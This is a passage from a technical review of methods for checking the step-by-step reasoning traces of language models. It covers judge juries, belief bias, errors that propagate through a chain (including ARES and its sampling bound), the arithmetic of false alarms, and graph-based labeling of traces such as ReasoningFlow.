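Such a report can explain a defect, which a bare score from a process reward model cannot. One proof needed every solution of a certain equation, apart from 1, to have an absolute value below 1, but its argument ruled out only other solutions with an absolute value of exactly 1. The juror gave a counterexample from the simplest instance, *r*² + *r* − 2 = 0, whose solutions are 1 and −2. It rated the defect fatal because the rest of the case depended on the claim.

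These are some of the results on Hard2Verify:

| Judge | Balanced F1 | Cost for 200 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 alone | 83.9 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 73.7 | $79.13 |
| Best single run of gpt-oss-120b | about 69 | – |
| Three runs of gpt-oss-120b with debate | 82.3 | $12.35 |

The last two rows use an OpenAI model that anyone can download for free. Three copies beat Opus 4.6 at about a sixth of the price. Newer versions have replaced GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, so the best single judge today may well score higher, although GPT-5.4 scored 85.3 with Hard2Verify's original prompt, no better than the 85.8 that Pandit and colleagues reported for GPT-5.

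The gain came mainly from combining the steps that different jurors flagged. A majority vote on each step caught only 38–63% of the wrong steps, because jurors often flagged different ones. Flagging every step that any juror had flagged gave most of the benefit, and did better than debate for two of the six juries.

Judges that do well on finished proofs still struggle with raw traces. On DeltaBench, the improvement since early 2025 is much smaller. By the benchmark's own metric, GPT-4 Turbo scored 40.8, Opus 4.6 scored 43.4, and the gpt-oss jury scored 47.9.

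None of these scores takes the jurors' explanations into account, so a juror that flags the right step for the wrong reason gets full credit. The reason matters in testing an inference, because a reader needs it to know whether to correct a premise or find a better argument. Wang and colleagues ran one indirect test of the explanations. They took the 877 flagged AIME traces mentioned earlier, 57.6% of which had reached the right answer, and had the model that wrote them make a new attempt for each trace. The new attempts were right 71.2% of the time when the model was given only the locations of the defects, and 76.2% when it was also given the explanations and severities. So the explanations contained something useful, although this doesn't show how many of them were accurate.

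A single judge can also give more information. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) averages all the scores a judge might give, weighted by their probabilities. A judge that gives 15 out of 20 a probability of 0.6 and 10 a probability of 0.4 returns 13 instead of 15, which leads to fewer ties. With a finer scale, Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the better of two attempts at a computer task 77.5% of the time, up from 73.1%. Judging repeatedly and scoring separate criteria each added two or three percentage points. The judge scored whole attempts, so the gains for single steps could be different.

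Numerical scores also help a tester decide when to use a stronger check, such as a human expert. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) prove in *When to Trust the Cheap Check* that the best policy is to accept steps that score above an upper threshold, reject those that score below a lower one, and send the rest to the stronger check. The proof assumes that the scores are calibrated, so that, for example, 80% of the steps with a score of 0.8 are correct. A tester would need some expert labels to check whether a given judge's scores are calibrated.

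### Believable conclusions

People tend to accept a bad argument if they believe its conclusion and reject a good one if they don't. Psychologists call this belief bias, and AI researchers call it the content effect. In *On the Conflict between Logic and Belief in Syllogistic Reasoning* (1983), Evans, Barston and Pollard had people judge syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. They varied validity and believability independently, and people accepted these shares of the arguments:

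| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid argument | 71% | 10% |

People responded to logic, since they accepted valid arguments more often than invalid ones whether or not the conclusion was believable. But they accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions more often than valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions.

Language models have a similar bias, according to earlier research that *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) reviews. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) studies it with the same four combinations, and also asks models separately whether statements are true. Sadeddine and Suchanek found an instance in VANESSA, which approved this step:

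- All professional tennis players are athletes.
- Djokovic is an athlete.
- So Djokovic is a professional tennis player.

The program's language model had judged that the second line entails the third. Sadeddine and Suchanek think it probably did so because it had learned in training that Djokovic plays tennis.

This bias is a particular problem when testing reasoning traces. Strong models mostly write true statements, so most of their unjustified inferences probably have believable conclusions, as the Canberra line does. A biased judge accepts those inferences.

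SemEval, a yearly competition for language-processing programs, devoted a task to the problem in 2026. Organizers supplied 960 syllogisms for training, balanced over the four combinations, and *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) gives the size of the English test set as 191. Other parts of the task used more languages or added irrelevant premises. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) sets out the scoring:

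score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

The content effect is the average gap in accuracy between valid and invalid arguments, and between plausible and implausible ones, with the other property held fixed. In the 1983 results, people's accuracy on the four combinations was 89%, 56%, 29% and 90%, which averages 66%. The gaps were 60 and 34 points for validity and 33 and 61 points for plausibility, so the content effect was 47 points. They would score about 13.5.

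The formula heavily penalizes even a small content effect. If the 191 test items are spread evenly over the four combinations, a single mistake lowers a program's accuracy to 99.5%, produces a content effect of about one point, and cuts its score from 100 to about 58. Small differences in rank between good programs therefore mean little.

Competitors tried several ways to reduce the influence of plausibility. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes training a small classifier on syllogisms that a program generated from logical rules, with additional training goals that discourage it from relying on plausibility. *FregeLogic* adds formal verification to a language model's judgment, because plausibility does not affect a solver's result. Earlier studies cited in *SEF-CLGC* found that larger models make fewer mistakes but keep the same biases, so using a larger model is not enough.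 The same paper reports that systems that translate arguments into logic and use a theorem prover have done better at predicting validity.

VANESSA's results show that separating a check completely from content can make it miss many valid steps. With exact matching, the program treats two statements as related only if their wording is identical, so knowledge about Djokovic cannot affect its judgments. On the FOLIO traces, 97% of the steps it approved were valid, but it approved only 26% of the valid steps, because people and models rarely repeat a statement word for word.

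Another remedy is to replace familiar names with invented ones, such as "Velm" for Canberra, but this doesn't make a weak judge reliable. Sadeddine and Suchanek also tested the small Llama 3 judge on puzzles about made-up creatures such as "zumpuses", using traces in which 70% of the steps were valid. Of the steps the judge approved, 74% were valid, the same share as on FOLIO. It approved too many steps even when prior knowledge about the conclusion could not have influenced it.

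## Errors that carry forward through a long chain

In a long trace, a claim can follow correctly from the line above it and still be false because that line is false. Marking the claim as false doesn't show which earlier line needs repair.

### Three errors in one equation

You and colleagues illustrate this with an algebra question in which a fraction has the numerator *x* and the denominator 3*x* − 7, and equals 2/5. In simplified wording, the trace runs:

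1. The question says that *x*/(3*x* − 7) = 3/5.
2. So 5*x* = 9*x* − 20.
3. So *x* = 5.

Line 1 is an ungrounded step, because it miscopies 2/5 as 3/5. Line 2 is an invalid step, because multiplying out line 1 gives 9*x* − 21. Line 3 is a propagated error, because it follows correctly from line 2 but the right answer is 14.

A step can carry an earlier error forward and still be a justified inference. If 5*x* = 9*x* − 20, then *x* has to be 5, so the inference in line 3 is valid. But the claim that *x* = 5 has no support once someone strikes out the first two lines. A tester therefore needs two verdicts on line 3, one for the inference (justified) and one for the claim (unsupported).

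The same false sentence can also be a different kind of error depending on the trace. In an example from Lee and Hockenmaier, "Albert Einstein died in 1965" is ungrounded if the question gives the year as 1955. It is invalid if the trace derives it from the premises that he was born in 1879 and died at 76.

Researchers don't agree on how to label a step like "So *x* = 5" when it relies on an earlier mistake. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) discards every step after the first wrong one. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which covers reasoning about sound recordings, marks a later step as wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake, and gives it the same error type as that mistake. If a model describes a dog's bark that isn't in the recording and then uses the bark to choose an answer, the choice is labelled as a mistake about what is in the recording, not as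 bad reasoning. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had models keep a running total, and counted a correct addition to a wrong total as correct.

### Finding each step's premises

Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, give propagated errors a label of their own, "accumulation error". Their method works like this:

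1. A language model reads the trace up to a given step and lists the earlier steps that are its premises.
2. A judge model checks the step's calculation by itself, then checks its logic against the listed premises, without seeing the rest of the trace.
3. An ordinary program follows the links between steps. If a step passed but one of its premises didn't, the program labels it an accumulation error.

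For the equation, the model should list line 1 as the premise of line 2, and line 2 as the premise of line 3. The judge then passes line 3, but the program labels it an accumulation error because line 2 failed. Ling and colleagues' earlier format required a model to cite its premises while writing. In this method, a model identifies the premises afterwards, so it can work on ordinary traces.

Mukherjee and colleagues define a step's premises as a minimal set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it. These may not be the premises the trace gives. For the earlier inference "Anne is red, so Anne is big", a model looking for premises that verify the conclusion could list "Anne is kind", the fact that really makes her big. The judge would then pass an inference that the trace never made.

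Large models found most premises. GPT-4o listed 94% of them in solutions to school mathematics problems and 90% in solutions to competition problems. Of the steps it listed, 86% and 69% were premises. Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model, found 64% and 60% of the premises. The researchers worry more about missed premises than extra ones, because a judge can't verify a step without everything it needs. When testing stated inferences, though, an extra premise can do harm by making an unjustified inference look justified.

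When asked about one pair of steps at a time, GPT-4o missed fewer premises in correct solutions but listed many more false ones, often because it included premises of premises. This method also requires many questions for long traces, since 500 steps make 124,750 pairs.

The next table covers school mathematics solutions that reached a wrong answer. It shows the share of steps that each model labeled correctly, first when it saw the whole trace so far and then when it saw only the premises it had picked out.

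| Type of step | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 96.8% → 88.8% | 95.8% → 94.2% |
| Contains its own error | 60.9% → 75.3% | 48.2% → 55.1% |
| Propagated error | 12.0% → 57.5% | 13.2% → 44.9% |

The large jump in the last row probably comes partly from the bookkeeping in stage 3. When the model was given the whole trace, it had to recognize propagated errors itself, but when it was given the premises, it only had to judge each step, and the program worked out which errors were propagated.

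Across all the solutions, right and wrong, GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 4 to 11 percentage points on the four sets of problems. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on competition problems fell from 60.2% to 54.9%, so the method can make a weak judge less accurate. Another OpenAI model, o1-preview, supplied the reference labels. Two of the researchers checked 71 samples and disagreed with 4 of the premise labels and 5 of the error labels.

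Real errors were harder to find than artificial ones. On school problems, GPT-4o labeled 87% of steps correctly when the researchers had inserted the error, and 65% when the error had occurred naturally. Tests that use inserted errors are therefore likely to overstate a checker's accuracy on real ones.

### How ARES handles doubtful premises

Mukherjee and colleagues treat each premise as either right or wrong. ARES (Autoregressive Reasoning Entailment Stability), a method by You and colleagues, also allows for doubtful premises. It labels the facts in the question as base claims, C₁ to Cₙ, and the *m* steps of the trace as derived claims, Cₙ₊₁ to Cₙ₊ₘ. An entailment model, E, scores how strongly a set of premises supports a claim, from 0 to 1.

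The score for step *k* is an average over every way of keeping or dropping the claims before it:

τₖ = Σ Pr(α) × E(C(α), Cₙ₊ₖ)

Here α is a list that marks each earlier claim as kept (1) or dropped (0), C(α) is the set of kept claims, and the sum runs over every possible α.

The probability of a list builds up one claim at a time. Each base claim has a probability *p*ᵢ of being kept, which the tester chooses, so the base claims contribute:

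Pr(α) = ∏ *p*ᵢ^αᵢ × (1 − *p*ᵢ)^(1 − αᵢ)

(The published formula also has αᵢ as the second exponent, which must be a slip, because the probabilities would then not add up to 1.) For each derived claim, this is multiplied by the claim's entailment score if the claim is kept in the list, and by 1 minus that score if it is dropped. The paper prints only the factor for keeping a claim.

Suppose the facts in the question are certain, and step A has an entailment score of 0.9 given those facts. Suppose also that step B scores 0.8 if A is among the premises and 0.1 if it isn't. Then A's final score is 0.9, and B's is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73.

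In the fraction example, a good entailment model would give line 1 a score near 0, since it conflicts with the question. ARES would therefore almost never keep it as a premise. Lines 2 and 3 would then have nothing to follow from, so all three lines would score low. A checker that used every earlier line as a premise would pass line 3.

A low ARES score means that a claim lacks support going back to the question, but the inference that led to the claim may still be justified. To test the "so" in line 3, a tester still has to use the entailment model to check whether line 2 alone supports line 3.

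### The sampling guarantee

Every extra claim doubles the number of lists, so nobody can compute the full sum for a long trace. ARES estimates it by sampling:

1. Keep each base claim with its probability *p*ᵢ.
2. Score the next step against the claims kept so far, and record the score.
3. Keep the step as a premise with a probability equal to that score, then return to 2 until the trace ends.
4. Repeat the whole pass *N* times and average the recorded scores for each step.

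You and colleagues prove how many passes are enough:

N ≥ ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the largest error the tester will accept in any score, and δ is the acceptable risk that at least one of the *m* scores is off by more than ε. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the probability that one score is off by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2Nε²). Adding up this bound for *m* steps gives 2m × e^(−2Nε²), and requiring the total to be at most δ gives the formula.

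With 10 steps and both ε and δ at 0.1, the formula gives ln(200) / 0.02, or about 265 passes. The number grows slowly with the length of the chain, so 1,000 steps would need only 496. Many passes also repeat questions already put to the entailment model, and the program can reuse the stored answers. In practice, ARES used between 3% and 31% of the theoretical number of samples, depending on the dataset. Cutting the passes from 265 to 17 made its results only slightly worse.

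The guarantee covers only the sampling error. It means that the estimates are probably close to τ, but τ is itself calculated from the entailment model's scores. If that model always gives 0.95 to an invalid step whose premises are certain, more passes won't correct the score. The phrase "soundness guarantees" in the paper's title is easy to misread on this point.

The entailment model's scoring method also affects which steps remain as premises. In one version, a language model chooses among seven labels from "very likely" to "very unlikely", and the program converts the label to a number, such as 0.8 for "likely" or 0.5 for "neutral". A step that its premises neither support nor oppose, such as the last step of the museum trace, could therefore remain a premise in half the passes.

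Valid steps can also get low scores. Suppose ten valid steps each depend on the one before, and the model calls each of them "likely" (0.8) when its premise is present and "very unlikely" when it isn't. The tenth step then scores 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. That would be right if each step really had a one-in-five chance of being wrong, but a model that is just cautious in its wording would give low scores to the last steps of every long proof.

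### Artificial chains and real traces

You et al. compared ARES with seven other methods, using GPT-4o-mini as the entailment model. They scored the methods by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to recognizing good steps and faulty ones.

| Dataset | ARES | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| ClaimTrees | 0.903 | 0.628 |
| CaptainCookRecipes | 0.633 | 0.589 |
| DeltaBench | 0.708 | 0.699 |
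| PRMBench | 0.640 | 0.643 |

The researchers built the first two datasets to contain propagated errors. ClaimTrees consists of chains of abstract rules. In one example, the trace derives SG from AZ using a nonexistent rule, then derives C6 from SG using a real one. Checking each step against everything before it catches the first mistake but gives the second step a perfect score. ARES scores both steps at 0, because it has already dropped SG when it checks the second.

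Longer chains make the difference bigger. With 5 steps, a judge that read the whole chain scored 0.803 and ARES scored 0.873. With 50 steps, the judge scored 0.385 and ARES 0.890. (These ARES figures come from a version that always keeps the base claims.)

ARES's advantage almost disappears on DeltaBench and PRMBench, whose solutions are much closer to real reasoning. The paper's text describes ARES as the best method on both, but the whole-trace judge scores slightly higher on PRMBench in the reported results. Both gaps are too small to mean much.

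You et al. explain that the more natural datasets contain few propagated errors, and that annotators haven't always labeled the ones that exist. Another of their experiments indicates that dropping bad premises helps only if later steps use them. When they added mistakes that no later step relied on to artificial chains, checking each step against everything before it scored at least 0.98, almost the same as ARES.

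The entailment model is probably another reason. It can judge a step in ClaimTrees mostly by checking whether a rule is on a list, but in competition mathematics it has to do the mathematics, and ARES can't correct its mistakes. With the small model Qwen3-4B, which often accepted the next step regardless of its content, ARES scored 0.498 on DeltaBench, below five of the seven other methods.

ARES did look useful in one test on PRMBench, where the task was to tell a correct solution from a damaged copy using only the score of the last step. ARES chose correctly 66% of the time, and no other method got above 31%. The other methods did worse than the 50% expected from guessing, perhaps because the last step usually follows from the one before it in both versions, which leads to ties. But when the average score of all steps was used, simply checking each step against everything before it got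 79%, and ARES got 73%.

All these methods judge steps in order, so a later step can't change the verdict on an earlier one. Kim, Falet and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning*, instead search for the best set of true/false labels for the whole trace. Their program starts with a guess, flips one label at a time, and favors changes that raise the joint probability a language model assigns to the labels and the known correct answer. With Llama 8B, it labeled 96% of steps correctly on logic puzzles with inserted errors, compared with 54% for the best of four prompting methods. On school mathematics, the figures were 65% and 57%. The search needs the correct answer, but the researchers also trained a model on its results that labels steps without it. The labels record only whether each step is true, not whether it follows from what came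 before.

### False alarms when most links are good

Sinha and colleagues consider a model that gets each step right with the same probability *p*, independently of the others, and never corrects itself. Its chance of getting all *t* steps right is *p*ᵗ, which falls to one half after ln(0.5)/ln(*p*) steps. That is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9%.

The same arithmetic applies to links. Nobody has a good estimate of how many links in current traces are unjustified. If 1% were, a trace with 300 links would contain three unjustified ones on average, and only about 5% of such traces would contain none.

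Now suppose a checker catches 90% of bad links and wrongly flags 5% of good ones, which would be a respectable result on most benchmarks. Here is what happens to 1,000 links:

| | Links | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unjustified | 10 | 9 |
| Justified | 990 | 49.5 |
| All | 1,000 | 58.5 |

Only 9 of the 58.5 flags are right, or about 15%. With *b* for the share of links that are bad, *c* for the share of bad links caught and *f* for the share of good links wrongly flagged, the general formula is:

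share of flags that are right = *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

The checker would have to flag fewer than 1% of good links for half of its flags to be correct. At the original rate, requiring a trace to have no flags would be unworkable, because a flawless trace with 300 links would pass only about once in five million tries.

Benchmarks contain so many errors that they hide how unreliable a judge's flags can be when errors are rare. On Hard2Verify, where 42% of steps are wrong, GPT-5 caught about 79% of the wrong steps and flagged about 6% of the correct ones, so about nine in ten of its flags were right. At the same rates, only about 12% of its flags would be right on a trace where 1% of steps are wrong.

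The premises-only method finds more errors but also raises more false alarms. In competition solutions with right answers, GPT-4o's accuracy in labeling steps fell from 98.6% to 91.8% when it received only the premises. Over 300 steps, wrong labels would rise from about 4 to about 24. The method still did better overall in Mukherjee and colleagues' experiments, but two-thirds of the solutions they tested contained errors or ended in a wrong answer. On a long trace that is nearly all correct, the extra false alarms could easily outweigh the extra errors found.

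Assuming that a checker catches 90% of bad links is also optimistic when the fault is a missing premise. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested whether models could find flaws in short chains of reasoning. The models detected contradictions in 100% of calls and invented information in 95.6%, but they detected omitted premises in only 28.4%. Repeating the check didn't help much, since they noticed only 42% of the omissions at least once in five calls. When prompted to look for omissions, they caught more but also raised more false alarms. If a checker caught 28.4% of bad links and still flagged 5% of good ones, about 5% of its flags would be right.

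One remedy is to run a second check on only the flagged links. If the second checker had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, about 77% of the links that both flagged would be bad. But two language models often make the same mistake, such as failing to recognize a rule that most readers wouldn't need stated. A different kind of second checker, such as a solver or a person, should help more.

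A tester should also avoid counting one fault many times. If 40 later claims depend on one miscopied number, a checker that flags every unsupported claim will report 41 problems, even though the only fix needed is to correct that number and redo the later calculations. Tracing each claim back through its premises, as Mukherjee and colleagues do, lets the tester report the miscopied number as the fault and list the claims that depend on it underneath.

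### When one error makes another more likely

Errors tend to come in runs, although the arithmetic so far assumes they are independent. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) studied tasks in which a model must track an exact state, such as the order of a list after a series of swaps. Models made an error in 3.1% of steps after a correct step and in 8.9% of steps after a wrong one. The second figure presumably counts only new mistakes, since almost every later step would be wrong if inherited mistakes counted too.

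Those figures don't prove that one mistake causes the next, because a hard question could produce both. Sinha and colleagues have better evidence. They replaced a chosen share of a model's earlier running totals with wrong ones and measured its accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong totals rose, and larger models were no less affected. Thinking models were largely unaffected, but the planted mistakes were in earlier turns of a conversation, so this doesn't show that a thinking model is unaffected by mistakes in the trace it is still writing.

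*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a rough formula for how errors carry forward. If each step has probability *q* of failing when all earlier steps are correct, and *c* measures how much earlier errors add to the risk, step *t* fails with a probability of about *q*(1 + *c*)^(*t* − 1). With *q* at 1% and *c* at 0.01, the risk at step 100 is about 2.7%. The paper doesn't fit *c* to any data, so the formula is only an illustration.

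An early mistake can also affect more steps than a late one. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that when a reasoning model's first step is wrong, its final answer is likely to be wrong too. This may be partly because difficult questions make both errors more likely, and models sometimes correct their mistakes in later steps. Still, a tester who lacks time to check every step would do well to start with the early ones that many later steps depend on.

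Runs of errors can make a tester's job easier. Suppose nine traces in ten have no bad links, and 10% of the links in the tenth are bad. The overall rate is still 1%. With 300 links per trace and the checker from the table, a clean trace would get about 15 flags, all of them wrong. The bad trace would get about 40, of which 27 would be right. A tester could use the number of flags to choose which traces to read, and about two-thirds of the flags in those traces would be right. This works only if the false alarms are spread evenly across traces, since a good proof in unusual notation might also get 40 flags.

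## Traces that branch, backtrack and correct themselves

A finished proof consists mostly of claims and the reasons for them. The raw trace of a reasoning model also contains plans, guesses, doubts and abandoned attempts, and a tester has to find the inferences among them before checking any. Here is a longer invented version of the museum trace:

1. First I need to work out how long the visitor has.
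2. The museum closes at 17:00, so the visitor can go in until 17:00.
3. Wait, last entry is an hour before closing.
4. So last entry is at 16:00.
5. Suppose the visitor missed this bus and took the next one, at 16:20.
6. Then they couldn't get in.
7. But the question is about the 15:45 bus, so let's go back to that.
8. The visitor has 75 minutes, which sounds like plenty.

Only lines 2, 4, 6 and 8 contain conclusions about the museum or the visit. Line 1 is a plan, line 3 casts doubt on line 2, and the "so" in line 7 introduces a change of direction. Line 6 holds only under the supposition in line 5, so a checker that treated it as an unconditional claim would wrongly report an error. Line 8 states a result without a connective.

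Line 2 is the hardest to handle. Its conclusion is wrong, and the next two lines correct it, but lines 4 and 8 both depend on its first half, which gives the closing time. A checker that discarded the whole line would remove a premise from two good inferences.

### Cutting a trace into steps

Most researchers start a new step at every blank line. Wang and colleagues, who built Reasoning Jury, point out that this can split a piece of code, a calculation or a list of cases, and that it works badly for models that rarely leave blank lines. They start a new step only when the text before the blank line ends with a period, question mark or exclamation mark. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026), which covers 6,000 traces on competition mathematics, instead treats every non-empty line as a segment.

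A language model can split a trace into steps by meaning, but Wang and colleagues warn that it may split the trace differently on each run and change the text while copying it. *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* (2026) describes a way to prevent changes to the text. A program first splits the trace at sentence ends and line breaks, and the model only labels whether each fragment starts a new step, so joining the steps always reproduces the original text.

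Where a trace is cut into steps affects which inferences a test can check. Line 2 of the museum trace contains both a premise and its conclusion, so a program that cuts at sentence ends and compares whole steps never tests the inference marked by "so". Cutting at every "so" would separate the premise from the conclusion, but it would also create a step from "so let's go back to that", which draws no conclusion.

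### ReasoningFlow's nodes and edges

Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, cut more finely. They split a sentence when its parts do different jobs, as in "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check." Each piece becomes a node in a graph, with one of eight labels:

| Label | Role | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | What to do next | First I need to work out how long the visitor has. |
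| Fact | Outside knowledge | An hour has 60 minutes. |
| Reasoning | Something new, drawn from earlier nodes | So last entry is at 16:00. |
| Restatement | A repeat of the question or an earlier node | The museum closes at 17:00. |
| Assumption | A premise that may be false | Suppose the visitor took the next bus. |
| Example | An illustration of a general point | Someone who arrives at 15:50, for instance, could go in. |
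| Reflection | An opinion about earlier nodes | That sounds like plenty. |
| Conclusion | An answer to the question | So the visitor can see everything. |

Skipping this sorting leads to many false alarms. When Lee and colleagues ran a leading process reward model on these traces, between 24% and 51% of the errors it flagged were in planning or reflection nodes, which make no true-or-false claims about the problem.

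Edges run from earlier nodes to later ones and have 14 labels. Three of them are easy to confuse when looking for links:

- *Infer* goes from a premise to a result, for example from the closing time to "So last entry is at 16:00".
- *Verify* goes from a statement to a plan to check it, such as "Let me double-check that". The plan doesn't give a reason for or against the statement.
- *Attack* goes from a statement to a later one that contradicts or corrects it. "The visitor can go in until 17:00" has an attack edge to "So last entry is at 16:00".

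The other eleven record such things as which step carries out a plan and whether a reflection is positive, negative or uncertain. One of them, *support*, has a misleading name, because it links two matching results that the model reached independently, not a premise and its conclusion.

A tester therefore mainly needs the *infer* edges, but these don't show how strong the support has to be, because the label covers deductions, calculations and generalizations from examples. Lee and colleagues kept it broad partly because they expected the check to be the same for every kind of inference. That seems wrong for this purpose, since three examples can be good evidence for a pattern without entailing it. Lee and colleagues also adopt Mukherjee and colleagues' definition of premises, so an *infer* edge may start from a step that verifies the result but isn't the reason the trace gives.

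### How well people and programs find the links

Four of the ReasoningFlow researchers labeled 31 traces by hand, about 2,100 steps of mathematics, physics and chemistry, with two people working independently on each trace. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.89 for nodes and 0.92 for edges. Annotators in the study by Jacovi and colleagues reached only 0.46 on whether a step was logically correct. Annotators apparently find it much easier to agree on what the stated reason is than on whether it is good. However, the ReasoningFlow annotators had helped design the labels. Both people working on a trace also started with it divided into the same steps, so the figures don't measure disagreement about where to divide it.

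Lee and colleagues then had language models label 1,260 traces containing 247,700 steps in total. Five models wrote the traces in response to competition mathematics problems (AIME), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and debate topics. On AIME, traces from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, averaged 456 nodes. The average number of incoming edges per node ranged from 1.3 to 2.0 across models and topics.

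Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best model at finding edges, with an F1 score of 0.646 on the hand-labeled traces. F1 combines the share of real edges that a model finds with the share of its reported edges that are real, and an edge counts only if its label is also right. A QwQ trace with 456 nodes has roughly 590 to 910 edges. If both shares were 0.646, the model would miss or mislabel between 210 and 320 of them and report about as many incorrect edges.

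Even a perfect judge can't make up for this. If the program found each premise independently with a probability of 0.646, it would find both premises of a two-premise inference only 42% of the time. The judge would then often reject a good inference because a premise was missing, and it would never see an inference whose edges were all missing. The published score covers all the edge types together, so the score for *infer* alone could be higher or lower.

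In a later check, one person corrected the automatic labels on 30 traces, and the original labels scored 0.869 for edges against the corrected version. But people who edit a draft tend to leave doubtful cases alone, and Lee and colleagues expect that labeling from scratch would give a lower score. The earlier score of 0.646 may also be too high for the full collection, because the models received human segmentation in that test and had to segment the traces themselves afterwards. For 289 of the 1,260 traces, repeated technical failures also forced the researchers to use a weaker model, which had scored 0.583.

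### What happens to the errors

Lee and colleagues used the graphs to follow mistakes through the mathematics and science traces. A judge model marked the wrong reasoning steps, and a program looked for a path from each one to the final answer. In traces from reasoning models, 79.6% of the errors had no such path. Another 6.0% had a path to a right answer, and 14.4% had a path to a wrong one. The paper's counts by model give slightly different shares of 82.8%, 6.0% and 11.2%. About 95% of these errors come from the science questions, which are multiple choice.

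A missing edge would make an error look unused, so the researchers examined 30 errors that looked unused by hand. In 12 cases, the model had switched to another approach, and in 10 it had corrected the mistake. Three errors belonged to an assumption that the model later rejected, and two were irrelevant facts. Only the remaining three looked unused because the program had missed an edge.

When GPT-5.1 relabeled DeepSeek-R1's AIME traces, the share of errors that went unused barely changed, from 89.3% to 89.7%, but the share that led to a wrong answer fell from 7.0% to 1.1%. The finding that most errors go unused therefore looks fairly solid for reasoning models, while the smaller shares depend heavily on which model draws the edges. The finding doesn't hold for every older model. On AIME problems, 62.7% of the errors made by Qwen2.5-32B, which doesn't produce long reasoning, led to a wrong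 answer.

Reasoning models do much of their checking along the way. The traces averaged 19.1 local checks, in which the model questions or confirms a recent step, and 6.1 checks of the whole solution. Where a model explicitly corrected a step, the judge rated 84% of the replacements as correct, compared with 64% of the originals. The corrections helped on average, but most of the steps they replaced had apparently been right, so "Wait, no" doesn't prove that the previous step was wrong. Negative comments such as "This seems off" are also weak evidence of an error, since 45.6% of the steps they referred to were correct, compared with 78.1% for positive comments.

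The judge also makes mistakes. The researchers checked 153 of the errors it reported and found that 94 were real, 29 were somewhat real and 30 were not errors.

A tester can also look for links inside the model by hiding one step and measuring how the probabilities of the words in a later step change. Lee and colleagues compared such measurements with their edges for two models. The measurements predicted the edges no better than choosing the nearest earlier steps did. Among 30 of the strongest measured connections without an edge, annotation mistakes explained the missing edge in only 7. A measured influence between two steps therefore doesn't establish that the trace presents one as a reason for the other.

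### Predicting the answer from the shape of a trace

Other researchers turn traces into graphs to predict whether the final answer is right. *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one program that does this, LCoT2Tree. A language model first writes a short outline of the solution. The program cuts the trace at phrases such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", and the language model matches each piece to one or more stages of the outline. The model also labels each piece as continuing the previous one, exploring, backtracking or verifying.

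The program then builds a tree. If a piece belongs to a later stage than the piece before it, the program places it under that piece. Otherwise, the program returns to the most recent piece from an earlier stage and starts a new branch there. A piece can therefore sit below another without following logically from it. Finally, a graph neural network, a model that takes the nodes and their connections as input, learns to tell trees with right answers from trees with wrong ones.

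LCoT-GV, by Jaulmes and Alam, splits the trace at eight common keywords, including "So" and "Wait", and connects the steps with an entailment classifier, without using the language model. For each new step, it considers the last 30 steps on the current branch, earlier points where the trace forked, and the ends of other branches as candidates for a link. It gives the classifier each candidate with the few steps before it, and keeps up to three links for entailment and two for contradiction. A graph network then predicts whether the answer is right.

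The table shows how often each method predicted correctly for traces from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1. Half of the answers were right, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Method | Code | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the trace alone | 81.6% | 74.1% |
| LCoT2Tree | 82.2% | 80.8% |
| LCoT-GV | 88.8% | 69.9% |

On MATH, a set of competition problems, LCoT-GV did worse than a program that only measured the trace's length. The first two rows of the table repeat figures that Jiang and colleagues published in 2025, while Jaulmes and Alam generated their own traces, so small differences don't mean much.

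More importantly, none of these figures measures whether the links are right. The networks learned from whether the final answer was correct, so a trace that reached "Canberra" through the parliament building would count as a correct example in training. Nobody compared LCoT-GV's links with links marked by people.

One of Jaulmes and Alam's experiments suggests that the program's success comes mostly from what the steps are about, and that the links contribute little by themselves. When they replaced the information about each step's wording with facts about its place in the graph, such as its number of parents, accuracy fell to 47.8% on MATH but was still 66.5% on code.

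Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for LCoT2Tree. They found well-structured traces with wrong answers, often because of a miscalculation or a misread question. Other traces reached the right answer by guessing or trying every option.

In *REASONINGLENS*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) present a program that splits a trace at words such as "but" and "wait", draws one graph of the overall strategy and a more detailed one for each part, and has a language model search for five kinds of error. They tested it on 130 traces into which GPT-5.4 had inserted errors. Logical errors, which include conclusions that don't follow, were among the hardest to find. F1 scores for these ranged from 34.6 to 60.3 out of 100, depending on the model used. The best model found 48% of them, compared with 88% of the cases of "overthinking", such as repeated checks that achieved nothing.

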